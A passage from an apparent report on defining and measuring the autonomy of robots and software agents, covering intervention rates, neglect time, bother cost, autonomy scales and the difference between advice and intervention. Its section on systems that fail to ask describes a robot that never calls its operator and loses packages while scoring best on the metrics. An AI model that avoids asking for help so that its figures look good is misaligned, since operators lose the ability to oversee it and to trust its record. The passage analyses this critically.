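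The product also assumes that a system attains all its goals under the same uncertainties. Suppose a robot can deliver letters in five kinds of weather but parcels in only two. For letters alone the product is 1 × 5 = 5, and for letters and parcels together it is 2 × 2 = 4. Antsaklis takes a system's maximum level to be the largest product that any choice of goals yields. Here that is 5, the same as if the robot could not deliver parcels at all.

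Antsaklis also offers a version based on intervention, L = M<sub>G</sub> / M<sub>I</sub>, where M<sub>I</sub> measures the intervention the system needs. A smart thermostat scores higher than a simple one because its owner doesn't have to change the setting at bedtime. The two formulas agree only if M<sub>I</sub> × M<sub>U</sub> = 1, so that halving the help a system needs is equivalent to doubling the uncertainty it can handle. He applies both formulas to the driving levels defined by SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. These levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). He sets M<sub>G</sub> to 10 for every level, since the goal is always to drive as well as a human under normal road conditions, and assigns the other values by judgment. The table shows his figures for uncertainty and one of his two sets of figures for intervention.

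| SAE level | M<sub>U</sub> | L = 10 × M<sub>U</sub> | M<sub>I</sub> | L = 10 / M<sub>I</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A Level 4 car has 80% of the autonomy of a Level 5 car by one calculation and 5% by the other. Both calculations put the levels in the same order, but Antsaklis built that order into the figures he chose. The example shows how the formula works, but it can't establish how much more autonomous one car is than another.

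The assumption that a system needing less help handles more uncertainty is reasonable when each intervention makes up for something the system cannot handle. If every heavy door counts as a separate condition, a robot that opens more of them copes with more conditions and needs less help. The assumption fails when a rule requires the intervention. A robot that can judge every crosswalk correctly but must ask an operator at each one handles a lot of uncertainty and still needs a lot of intervention.

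The autonomy of two robots can sometimes be compared without numbers. If one robot can do everything the other can, under all the same conditions and some others, it is more autonomous on any sensible choice of measures. Antsaklis accepts that systems are fairly easy to compare when they share the same goals, and harder when their goals differ.

### Autonomy as a relation

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, describe a line of research that treats autonomy as a social notion. On this view, a machine is autonomous from somebody, and the degree depends on how the two divide responsibility. They read Sheridan's levels this way, as assuming the machine has some ability and specifying who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting its behavior. They group level 1 as teleoperation, levels 2 to 5 as asking before acting, levels 6 to 9 as acting and then telling, and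 level 10 as autonomous. Level 6 fits poorly under acting and then telling, because the computer has to announce its action in time for a veto.

If autonomy is a relation, a change of operator can change it. Suppose the previous operator insisted on approving every road crossing, and a new one lets the robot cross quiet roads by itself. The robot has become more autonomous in the relational sense, although its hardware and software are the same. Other researchers reject this and define autonomy by what the agent can do for itself. They would say the robot is as autonomous as before, and the new operator is making better use of it.

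Goodrich and colleagues base their own measures on capability. A robot's success potential is the set of all possible courses of events, from any starting point, in which its program leads to the goal before a deadline. Its fulfillment is the share of its possible courses of events that succeed. A robot with high fulfillment seldom needs to rely on others. A thermostat that only has to stop a room from getting too warm can have perfect fulfillment, and so be highly independent, even though it can do very little.

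They rank one robot above another only if its success potential contains everything in the other's and more. In one simulation, three programs each tried 50 times to cross a grid on which the robot often moved in an unintended direction. One program reached the goal in every trial where a second did, and in others too, so it ranked higher. The third succeeded only twice, but one of those successes was in a trial where both others failed, so under their rule the best program doesn't outrank the worst. This standard is very strict when chance plays such a large part, since one lucky run can prevent a ranking. But it avoids the arbitrary weights that Antsaklis's product needs.

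Goodrich and his co-authors also count what a robot achieves with human help. A robot whose operator opens doors can reach more destinations than it could alone, so its success potential grows, and by their definition its level of autonomy rises. Antsaklis's second formula instead divides by the help the robot needs, so a robot that needs more intervention gets a lower score.

Helping one robot also leaves the operator less attention for other work. If an hour of help lets one robot make ten more deliveries, but the operator could have used that hour to free several stranded robots that would have made twenty, the fleet makes ten fewer deliveries than it could have. Goodrich and his co-authors illustrate this with hypothetical curves. If the robot can do everything alone, full autonomy is best for the team. If it can't, a robot that asks first may achieve the most itself, but one that acts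 and then reports may be better for the team because it takes less of the operator's time.

### Autonomy as authority

The software that keeps online services running shows how far authority can differ from ability. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, review systems that detect faults in such services, look for the cause and sometimes repair it. They treat autonomy as a matter of authority, and define a system's level by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision:

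- *L0, offline analytic*: it scores or ranks the data that people give it.
- *L1, copilot*: it finds information, explains it and recommends what to do, but a person carries out every action.
- *L2, read-only investigator*: it chooses its own queries but changes nothing.
- *L3, supervised operator*: it prepares or carries out a limited action that a person has explicitly approved.
- *L4, bounded closed loop*: it detects problems, investigates them and carries out reversible actions that people have approved in advance.

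Each level also has minimum safeguards. An L2 system needs a limit on its queries and a rule for when to stop. At L3, the operator must be able to preview and reverse an action. An L4 system must have a kill switch and checks on its results. A better model does not by itself justify moving a system up a level.

Zhao and colleagues record capability separately from autonomy, by the stages of an incident a system can handle. A system that is excellent at diagnosis may have permission only to read data, while one with no general ability to diagnose may be allowed to take one recovery action that people have approved in advance. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, 14 were copilots, six were read-only investigators and two could make changes within narrow limits. Neither of those two had controlled evidence of its effects on a live service.

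The audit classifies systems by what they did in their developers' evaluations, so it does not show what companies allow them to do in daily use. The levels also indicate little about independence. An L2 investigator that needs an engineer's help with nine cases in ten has the same level as one that needs help with one in ten. An administrator can raise or lower a system's authority in a minute because it is a permission, but improving the investigator's diagnosis may take months.

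### What current scales count

The number of autonomy scales for software agents has grown, but none of these meanings has become standard. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) collect four scales. One comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted the SAE driving levels, and another from Morris and colleagues, who link autonomy to progress toward artificial general intelligence. The other two come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and the OECD.

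| Scale | What its levels describe | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks the system does alone | One automated task | All tasks, without oversight |
| Morris and colleagues | The system's role | Tool | Agent |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Operator | Observer |
| OECD | Who decides on an action | The system only recommends | The system acts with no human involved |

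Suppose a delivery robot travels alone on open ground and asks for approval at crosswalks. On the first scale it is probably at level 3 of 5, because it does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. On Morris and colleagues' scale, level 4 of 5 fits it better than level 3, because the robot leads the work and the human gives guidance. It is also at level 4 on the user's-role scale, where the user is an approver who steps in when the agent cannot get past an obstacle. On the OECD's four-level scale, it is at the second-lowest level at crosswalks, where it needs approval, and at the second-highest on open ground, where it acts unless someone stops it. Saying that the robot has "level 4 autonomy" is therefore of little use without naming the scale.

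The scales also differ in what counts as progress. If the robot learned to unpack its own cargo, it might move up the task scale, but the user's role would stay the same as long as the robot still asked at crosswalks. The robot would move up the OECD scale without learning anything if the university dropped the approval rule. According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability tests, which would not detect this second change.

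Another disagreement is whether versatility counts toward autonomy. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, defines autonomy with respect to a single task. A system is autonomous if it can turn a request into actions that fulfill it, without the user's intervention. He grades autonomy by how much the user intervenes and by how diverse the situations are in which the system works correctly. He treats the ability to do more kinds of task as a separate property, generality, which Lassiter and Bent also list apart from autonomy. If the robot learns to collect library books, Antsaklis would call it more autonomous and Molina would call it more general.

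The difference matters when comparing machines. If every goal and every intervention counts equally, Antsaklis's second formula gives the same score to a robot that does ten kinds of errand and needs ten interventions a day as to a robot that does one kind and needs one. An operator who has to make those interventions would not consider the two equivalent. Molina's separation shows the difference between them, but it requires a description with several parts instead of one number.

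### The dispute over a single ladder

A single scale of autonomy has to rank every machine above, below or level with every other, but even the campus robot does not stay at one level. It needs approval in some places and not in others, so Basich and colleagues assign a level to each combination of state and action instead of to the robot as a whole. A machine may also gain autonomy without its operator losing control, although a single scale suggests otherwise. An operator who no longer has to steer the robot around every bench may have more control over the things that matter, such as its route and the order of its deliveries.

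Some researchers also doubt that levels of automation predict what people will do. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They see a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations, and they want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations. Their objection applies to models based on human information processing, including the four-function model, so replacing a single scale of levels with four does not answer it.

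Categories of autonomy are useful because regulators and operators have to make decisions that come in categories, such as whether a driver has to watch the road or whether a data center needs an engineer on call at night. In the category from the American policy statement behind Li and colleagues' criteria, the driver must stay available and the manufacturer must design the system to allow enough time for the handover. Zhao and colleagues' levels for service operations also state what the human is responsible for at each level. Molina notes that AI governance includes setting oversight requirements in proportion to a system's autonomy, which is hard to do without some way of sorting systems. Even Antsaklis, who proposes a numerical measure, calls the SAE scale useful.

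This reply is convincing for authority, because people grant permissions in steps and can write down what each step allows. It is weaker for capability and independence, which change gradually and vary with the task and the weather. Simple categories mislead when someone reads a level of permission as a grade of skill. An L4 system may be a simple program with permission to restart one server, while an L2 system may be much better at finding out why the server failed. A permission limited to a specific task and conditions, such as "may cross the library road without approval in daylight", is still simple enough for an operator to use and does not rank the robot against other machines.

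### A working definition

Independence is the most useful of these meanings for studying whether advice can spare an operator later work. The degree of autonomy is how far a system can reach its goals without intervention, for a stated set of tasks and conditions. A level of autonomy is a named mode of operation defined by the human involvement it requires, such as approval before each action. If a robot that must ask before opening any door finds a route with fewer doors, it stays at the same level, but its degree of autonomy rises because it needs fewer approvals.

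Stating the tasks and conditions prevents a robot from appearing more autonomous merely because it has started to reject difficult errands. Versatility therefore raises the degree of autonomy only when the stated tasks or conditions require it. A robot that learns to work in the rain has the same degree of autonomy as before for dry-weather deliveries, but a higher one for a set of deliveries that includes rainy days.

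Under this definition, authority matters only insofar as it affects interventions, which include required approvals. The definition does not include a rule for weighing a two-second approval against a half-hour rescue, so researchers have to choose one when they build numerical measures on it.

The largest omission from the degree of autonomy is what happens when the system does not succeed alone. Two robots that each complete 90 of 100 deliveries without intervention have the same degree of autonomy, even if the first stops and calls its operator, who helps it finish the remaining ten, while the second carries on alone and loses those ten packages.

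## Measuring how autonomous a system is

The simplest measure of a system's autonomy is its intervention rate, which is the number of interventions divided by the number of tasks, the distance traveled or the hours worked. It requires only a log of interventions and a record of the work done. Suppose two delivery robots make 1,000 trips each. Robot A needs help 10 times, and each intervention takes 20 minutes because someone has to walk over and free it. Robot B needs help 50 times, but each intervention takes one minute because the operator only has to look at a camera image and answer a question. By intervention rate, A is five times as autonomous as B, although it takes up 200 minutes of operator time and B takes up 50.

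Operator time per task gives the opposite ranking. A uses 10 × 20 = 200 minutes, or 12 seconds per trip, while B uses 50 × 1 = 50 minutes, or 3 seconds per trip. This measure requires recording when each intervention starts and ends, which is harder than counting calls. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that most of an operator's effort is mental, so nobody can see exactly when it begins and ends. They suggest giving operators a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measuring how much of it they complete. If they complete more after a change to the robot, the robot probably demands less of their attention.

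Operators also spend time planning. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, includes a ratio of operator time to robot time. If an operator spends five minutes entering a route that the robot then follows for an hour, the ratio is 1:12, though a log of calls for help would show none on that trip.

### Neglect time

Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. To measure it, researchers set a threshold, such as half the robot's normal speed toward its destination, and record performance from the moment the operator stops paying attention. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot travels in a given direction until it meets an obstacle. On a single run its speed stays constant and then drops to zero, but its average speed over many runs declines gradually.

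Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure neglect time. Researchers can put the robot in a random place with a random goal and time how long it makes adequate progress. Or they can observe a real operator and time the interval from one instruction to the next, or to the drop in performance if that comes first. The second method accounts for operators who notice a problem before the robot does, but it also depends on how much they trust the robot, because a nervous operator who intervenes early shortens the measured neglect time.

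More autonomous robots generally tolerate neglect better. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes experiments with four control systems that gave a robot different amounts of autonomy. Operators could neglect the more autonomous versions for longer with less loss of performance.

Waiting time, the time between a request and its answer, is separate from neglect time. A robot that has stopped at a door has already fallen below the threshold when it calls for help, so its neglect time is over and its waiting time begins. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people remotely helping automated vehicles past road works, found that the average wait per request rose with the number of requests. Waits were shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory.

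Neglect time (NT) and the time an interaction takes (IE, for interaction effort) together give the share of an operator's time that one robot demands:

attention demand = IE / (IE + NT).

Suppose each trip includes 30 minutes of travel without help. A then works for an average of 3,000 minutes between calls and B for 600. A takes up 20/3,020 of its operator's time, or about 0.7%, and B takes up 1/601, or about 0.2%. The inverse of this share, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out, estimates how many robots one person can run. It is 151 for A and 601 for B. Real operators could manage far fewer, because calls coincide and the operator has to remember what each robot was doing. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) similarly uses neglect tolerance to work out how much time an operator has for other tasks or robots.

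Slowing a robot down improves its neglect time, which is a weakness of the measure. At half speed, B would take twice as long to reach each difficult spot, so its neglect time would double to 1,200 minutes. But it would still make 50 calls per 1,000 trips, and every package would arrive later.

### Bother cost

Bother cost is the burden that a system's requests place on its operator, counting both how often it asks and how long each answer takes. No formula for it is standard. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which considers several software tasks that compete for one person's attention, comes close. It looks for the way of working with the lowest expected value of

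Σ w<sub>i</sub>C<sub>i</sub> + Σ c<sub>i</sub>S<sub>i</sub> + Σ κ<sub>i</sub>Q<sub>i</sub> + ηH.

For each task i, C is the time until completion, S the number of searches the software makes and Q the number of questions it submits. H is the total number of answers the human gives. The weights w, c, κ and η are the penalties for a period of delay, a search, an interruption and an answer. A question the software withdraws before anyone answers still incurs the penalty κ, because it has already interrupted someone. The terms with κ and η make up the bother cost.

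The operator's answers to the two robots differ in length, so it makes sense to measure the bother in minutes. If the operator also loses k minutes of concentration with each interruption, the total is 200 + 10k minutes for A and 50 + 50k for B. The totals are equal when k is 3.75. B is less of a bother to someone whose only job is to answer robots, but A is better for a librarian who needs ten minutes to get back to other work after each call.

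The value of k has to come from studying the people involved. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests software agents that have a limited budget for interruptions. It compares them at equal numbers of questions and at equal cost, and collects human judgments of the burden. Steinfeld and colleagues suggest counting the interruptions that operators rate as non-critical.

Delay also affects the people receiving the packages. If the operator takes five minutes to respond to each call, A's trips lose 10 × 25 = 250 minutes and B's lose 50 × 6 = 300. B causes more delay even though it takes less of the operator's time. Steinfeld and colleagues divide response time into delivering the request, noticing it, understanding the situation and carrying out the help. A louder alert might shorten the time the operator takes to notice a request, but not the time needed to understand the situation.

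### How easier routes improve the scores

All of these measures depend on where the robots work. Suppose half of the 1,000 trips include a road crossing. On those trips, A calls 2 times in 100 and B calls 9 times in 100. On the other trips, A never calls and B calls once in 100. This gives the original totals of 10 and 50 calls. The university then opens a new package room, and only one trip in ten still crosses a road.

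| Per 1,000 trips | Half cross a road | One in ten crosses a road |
|---|---|---|
| A: calls | 10 | 2 |
| A: operator minutes | 200 | 40 |
| B: calls | 50 | 18 |
| B: operator minutes | 50 | 18 |

Both robots seem to have improved greatly, although neither has changed. If the university had given B advice about crossings in the same week, the advice might have seemed to explain B's apparent improvement. Different routes can also reverse a comparison between the robots. If A made only trips with crossings and B made only trips without them, A would call 20 times per 1,000 trips and B only 10.

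Reporting the rates separately for each kind of trip solves this particular problem, because the rates on each kind stayed the same. Measuring calls per kilometer does not solve it, because a robot can halve that rate by adding a kilometer of empty path to every one-kilometer trip, even though this makes its deliveries slower.

### The NIST framework

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in the NIST working group's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, characterize a machine by the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans. They explain that independence alone is not enough to measure autonomy, since a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, but few people would call it highly autonomous.

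Each of the three axes has its own measures:

- *Human independence* includes the ratio of intervention time to mission time, the share of the plan that people prepare in advance, the operator's workload, and whether the operator assigns whole missions or controls individual motors.
- *Mission complexity* includes the number of subtasks, the collaboration required, and how much the machine has to plan as it goes.
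- *Environmental complexity* includes the ratio of possible choices to correct ones. In an open field where every direction is acceptable the ratio is 1, and if no choice is correct it is infinite.

The ratio of choices does not measure how difficult the correct choice is to carry out, so the framework rates that difficulty separately. For example, a railway and a tunnel through rubble may each offer only one way forward, the correct one, so both have a ratio of 1 even though the tunnel is harder to get through.

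To score a machine, evaluators divide its mission into subtasks, rate the smallest ones on each measure, and combine the weighted scores step by step. In the framework's example, a subtask scores 6 on one measure with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2, which gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. In the framework's calculation, giving a measure more weight raises the total, so two perfect scores of 10 would produce 11 with these weights. Huang and his co-authors leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

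The framework's reference levels are too coarse for most questions about advice. Human interaction takes 66–95% of the time at level 1, 36–65% at level 4 and 6–35% at level 7, and approaches zero at level 10. Robots A and B would both be near the top on this measure because they take less than 1% of their operators' time, even though A takes four times as much as B.

Huang and colleagues think a single overall score is probably too simple. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 on the three axes add up to 15, as do 7, 2 and 6, but the researchers leave open whether that sum means anything. The axes also overlap, and difficulty depends on the machine. A large robot can cross a ditch that stops a small one, while a small robot can cross a bridge too narrow for the large one. roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels* describes the framework as a model for combining test results rather than a test itself, and says that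 the framework's drawbacks prevent people from applying it directly.

Its three axes are still useful for planning a comparison. If human involvement falls while the missions and environment stay the same, the system has become more independent, and nobody has to score how difficult the terrain is. Making the tests broad enough is difficult. The *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), a U.S. defense guide to testing autonomous systems, lists as a key challenge the need for these systems to observe, decide and act in many different conditions without an operator in continuous control.

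### Judging autonomy from behavior

The measures described so far need information from the operator or the designers, which an outside observer may not have. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) proposes estimating a machine's level of autonomy just by watching it. One military use he suggests is identifying other people's autonomous systems.

The method starts with a table of human actions, such as turning left at a certain speed and angle. The observer records the machine's actions and keeps those that appear in the table. If the human and observed sets contain the same actions, a program compares the two sequences:

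L ≡ ε(Σ H<sub>a</sub>, Σ O<sub>a</sub>).

H<sub>a</sub> is the sequence of human actions and O<sub>a</sub> the sequence of observed actions, both collected over the whole period. The edit distance ε is the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose a person would go left, straight, right, and the machine goes left, straight, right, left, straight. The machine's sequence has two additional actions, so the distance is 2 if each addition counts as one. Pittman assigns scores below 2 to level 1 on the driving scale, scores from 2 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to level 5. He treats the result as a minimum because observation cannot establish the maximum.

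The main problem is the assumption that a system is more autonomous the less it behaves like a human. A driverless car that drives exactly like a careful person gets the lowest score, below a faulty one that keeps circling the block. Someone watching from the pavement also cannot tell whether a remote operator is steering. Pittman gives no rule for fitting long sequences, which can differ by hundreds of changes, into a scale that ends at 5.9. He presents the measure as a theoretical proposal and does not test it on any machine.

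Pittman also lists a 2021 formula by Meakin that is closer to an intervention rate. It subtracts the number of interactions with a supervisor from the number of changes in the environment, then divides the result by the number of changes. A robot that meets 50 changes and interacts with its supervisor 5 times scores 0.9. The score accounts for how eventful a trip was, but calculating it requires the supervisor's records and a rule for what counts as a change.

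### Rating software agents by their code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rates software agents from their code, without running them. It covers applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models, and rates each on five attributes.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
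| Environment | Isolated, with further limits on access | Isolated from the host computer | Has access to the internet and the host computer |
| Order of work | Fixed in advance | Flexible, but with a limit | No set end |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user |
| Visibility | Displays or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

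Specific settings in the code determine most of the ratings. For human involvement, the raters look for a setting with the value "always", "terminate" or "never". The method has no formula for combining the five ratings into one score.

Three researchers rated the autonomy of ten applications. Seven received the highest rating for human involvement, and eight received it for actions. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.67 for the order of work but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools of their own that are hard to classify.

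Code inspection requires few resources and avoids the risk of running an unfamiliar agent. But it mostly measures authority rather than independence, so an agent's ratings could stay the same even if advice from its user halved the help it needs. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after several searches is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, since their categories do not answer this question.

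### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes their time horizons, which people often take as a measure of autonomy. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Cihon and colleagues include METR's task lengths in their comparison of autonomy scales, from a few minutes at the lowest level to weeks or months at the highest.

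The latest usable time-horizon estimate is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The newer Claude Mythos Preview has only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR (2026) says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A time horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The model may finish them much faster, so the figure does not measure how long it can work without an operator. It also does not show what happens when the model fails. Two models with the same horizon could need very different amounts of an operator's time. One might notice that it is stuck and ask a question that takes a minute to answer, while the other might hand over a wrong result that takes an engineer all day to find. The tests measure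 what the model completes without advice, so the horizon does not show whether one piece of advice would have turned a failure into a success.

### Disengagement reports

Driverless-car companies have a version of the intervention rate based on disengagements, which occur when a car's automated driving switches off or a test driver takes over. California has required companies testing these cars on its public roads to report their disengagements and miles driven, and people have ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

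These rankings have the same weakness as calls per kilometer, because a thousand miles of quiet suburban road are easier than a thousand miles in a city center. Companies can also count differently. Steinfeld and colleagues, like NIST, count only unplanned interactions as interventions. The California rules cover failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safe operation, so someone at the company must decide whether a particular takeover was necessary.

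Suppose a test driver takes over 100 times in 10,000 miles. Sixty of these takeovers are planned, 30 are precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and 10 prevent a collision. The car drives 100 miles per disengagement if the company counts every takeover, 250 if it leaves out the planned ones, and 1,000 if it counts only those that prevent a collision. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will have a worse figure than one that tells them to wait, even if the cars are identical.

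Disengagement counts can also miss remote help. If a car stops at a blocked lane and requests directions from a remote operator, its automated driving may stay on throughout, so the company may have no disengagement to report. A company could therefore improve its disengagement figure by replacing test drivers' takeovers with remote help, even if its cars needed as much help as before.

### Systems that fail to ask

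A robot that never calls an operator has a perfect intervention rate, even if it fails at its task. Suppose robot C makes the same 1,000 trips as A and B without contacting anyone and loses 60 packages, while A and B deliver every package. C scores best on calls, operator time and bother cost, although it is plainly the worst robot.

The system may also have a long neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich warn that performance at one moment can be misleading, because a robot may be approaching its target quickly while driving into a dead end. If it does not detect the mistake, its record shows good progress until it reaches the wall.

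One remedy is to count only the trips the robot completes correctly without intervention, in line with the definition of the degree of autonomy. By this measure A scores 990, B scores 950 and C scores 940, assuming no trip has more than one call. Not calling no longer raises C's score, but researchers still need to report separately how many trips succeeded with help and how many failed.

The quality of the requests needs its own measure. If a robot needs help on 50 trips, and calls for it on 40 of them and on 20 others that it would have completed alone, it has missed 20% of the cases where it needed help, and a third of its calls were unnecessary. Finding the missed cases requires someone to inspect the trips without calls. Finding the unnecessary calls is harder because the operator's answer prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done. Researchers can sometimes replay the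 situation in a simulator without the answer.

Steinfeld and colleagues argue that the less a robot can recognize its own problems, the more people have to monitor it. This monitoring takes operator time even if the robot never requests help. They suggest assessing whether a robot understands its limits, tracks its progress and detects its faults. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) propose a set of measures for robots that assess their own proficiency before, during or after a task.

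### What a before-and-after comparison must report

Suppose B's operator spends 30 minutes giving it advice about road crossings, and its calls fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 trips. To show that the advice reduced the need for help, a comparison must report at least:

- the tasks and conditions before and after, with separate results for easy and difficult ones;
- the number of trips that succeeded without help, succeeded with help, and failed;
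- the number of interventions, including required approvals, under the same counting rule in both periods;
- the operator's total time, including the time spent giving and checking the advice, and how long requests waited;
- the number of missed requests in a sample of trips on which the robot did not call;
- any other changes to the software, the permissions or the operator.

At one minute per call, B's advice saves 30 minutes per 1,000 trips, so it takes 1,000 trips to save as much time as the operator spent on it. It takes longer if the operator also has to check the stored advice every month.

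The comparison also needs enough trips to rule out luck. A fall in A's calls from 10 to 6 per 1,000 trips could be chance, because if calls occur independently and A's true rate is still 10, it will make 6 or fewer in 1,000 trips about 13% of the time. The best check is a second robot of the same kind that works on the same routes in the same weeks without the advice. If its calls fall just as much, the cause is probably something other than the advice, such as better weather or quieter roads.

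## How advice differs from intervention

The half hour that robot B's operator spent advising it about road crossings was an intervention, because it was an act of help. Advice differs from other interventions in that the robot still chooses what to do. An operator who takes the controls chooses the robot's actions and carries them out, while one who gives advice supplies information, a rule or a correction. Advice may also stay useful after the operator has gone back to other work, though often it does not.

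### Who chooses, who watches and what lasts

Operator contributions differ in who chooses the actions, whether the operator has to keep watching, and whether the contribution still applies on later occasions. The table compares six things an operator might do for a delivery robot on these three points.

| Contribution | Example | Who chooses the actions? | Must the operator keep watching? | Does it outlast the occasion? |
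|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Steering the robot through a doorway | Operator | Yes, until the robot has control again | No |
| Approval of one action | "Yes, cross now" | Robot proposes, operator can refuse | Only until the decision | No |
| Answered question | "That is a puddle, not a hole" | Robot | No | Only if the robot stores the answer |
| Changed goal | "Leave it at the front desk instead" | Robot | No | Until the robot reaches the new goal |
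| General rule | "Avoid the courtyard between lectures" | Robot, within the rule | No | Yes, until someone changes it |
| Standing permission | "You may open green doors here without asking" | Robot | No | Yes, until it expires or someone withdraws it |

The fewer options an operator's advice leaves the robot, the closer it comes to an order. If the robot asks whether the road is clear, and its program makes it cross whenever the answer is yes, an operator who says yes has in effect decided that it will cross. If the operator replies that the road is clear but icy, the robot has more to work out, such as how fast to go and whether another crossing would be better.

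A stored contribution can also go out of date. "The lift is broken" may be worth keeping for a week, but "a cyclist is coming" stops being true within seconds. A robot gains nothing by storing a single "yes", because an approval contains no general information about crossings, but the robot may be able to learn from a long series of approvals.

### Three meanings of "without further intervention"

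Suppose the robot finds the library gate locked, and its operator tells it that the east gate is open. A claim that the robot can now manage "without further intervention" could apply to the rest of this errand, to similar errands later, or to all future errands.

A claim about the rest of the errand is true if the robot reaches its destination without calling again, and the log of one trip is enough to check this. The claim can be false even when the advice was correct, for example if the robot calls ten minutes later about a heavy door.

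To reuse advice on similar later errands, the robot must store it, recognize when it applies, and confirm that it is still true. If the library gate is locked only in the evening, a robot that remembers "use the east gate" without the time of day will make a pointless detour every morning. It will not call its operator about the detour, so the call log will show a complete success.

No test can establish that the robot will never need help again. If it makes 300 evening trips without calling about the gate, its true rate could still be as high as one call per hundred trips, since a robot with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making 300 trips without a call (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The university may also rebuild the gate, and an operator who then has to withdraw the advice has intervened again. "For good" can therefore only mean until conditions change, and someone has to notice the change.

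### Advice-taking programs

The idea of improving a machine by telling it things is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In his example, a person at a desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the car is also at home. From these facts and some general ones about walking and driving, the program would deduce that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

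McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve the program's behavior just by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked. The program would choose the actions and keep the statement after the adviser left. At the conference where he presented the idea, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that finding the relevant premises is hard even for people. A robot with a thousand stored pieces of advice faces the same difficulty, because it has to work out which of them matter at a particular gate.

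Karen Myers and David Morley, of the research institute SRI International, worked on a more limited version four decades later. In *Policy-Based Agent Directability* (2003), people direct software agents through standing rules called policies. (This is the everyday sense of the word, not the planner's sense of a rule that covers every state.) The agents already had a library of ways to carry out tasks, and the rules restricted or ranked these options. Some rules set preferences about strategy, and others specified when the agent had to get permission or consult a person. For the campus robot, a preference might be to choose ramps over lifts, and a permission requirement might cover any delivery after midnight.

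Advice that the robot retains does not always reduce intervention. A permission requirement, for example, creates work for the operator because the robot now calls about deliveries it used to make alone. Rules can also conflict, a problem that Myers and Morley studied. If one rule bars the robot from the courtyard between lectures and another requires the shortest route for medicine, the robot needs a way to choose between them or has to ask the operator.

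A milder kind of advice appears in research on adjustable autonomy, in which the amount of human control can change during a task. Zilberstein contrasts teleoperation with advice in the form of "goal bias", citing work from 2012 by Côté and colleagues. One way to build such a bias into a planner is to change how it scores its options. Suppose a robot can take a 10-minute route through a courtyard or a 12-minute route around it. If the operator adds a 3-minute penalty to the courtyard route, the planner scores it as 13 minutes and the robot goes around. If roadworks then lengthen the other route to 20 minutes, the robot goes back to the courtyard route without new instructions, whereas a ban would have kept it out. The bias is more flexible than a ban, but the operator has to choose a large enough penalty, since a 1-minute penalty would not have changed the robot's original route.

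### Remote assistance and remote driving

SAE's standard J3016 separates advice from control for driverless cars. Its April 2021 edition, which the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board cites in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a person elsewhere does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating, or takes over as the fallback.

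In February 2026, U.S. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's remote specialists can only offer information or advice, and the truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody responds, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway.

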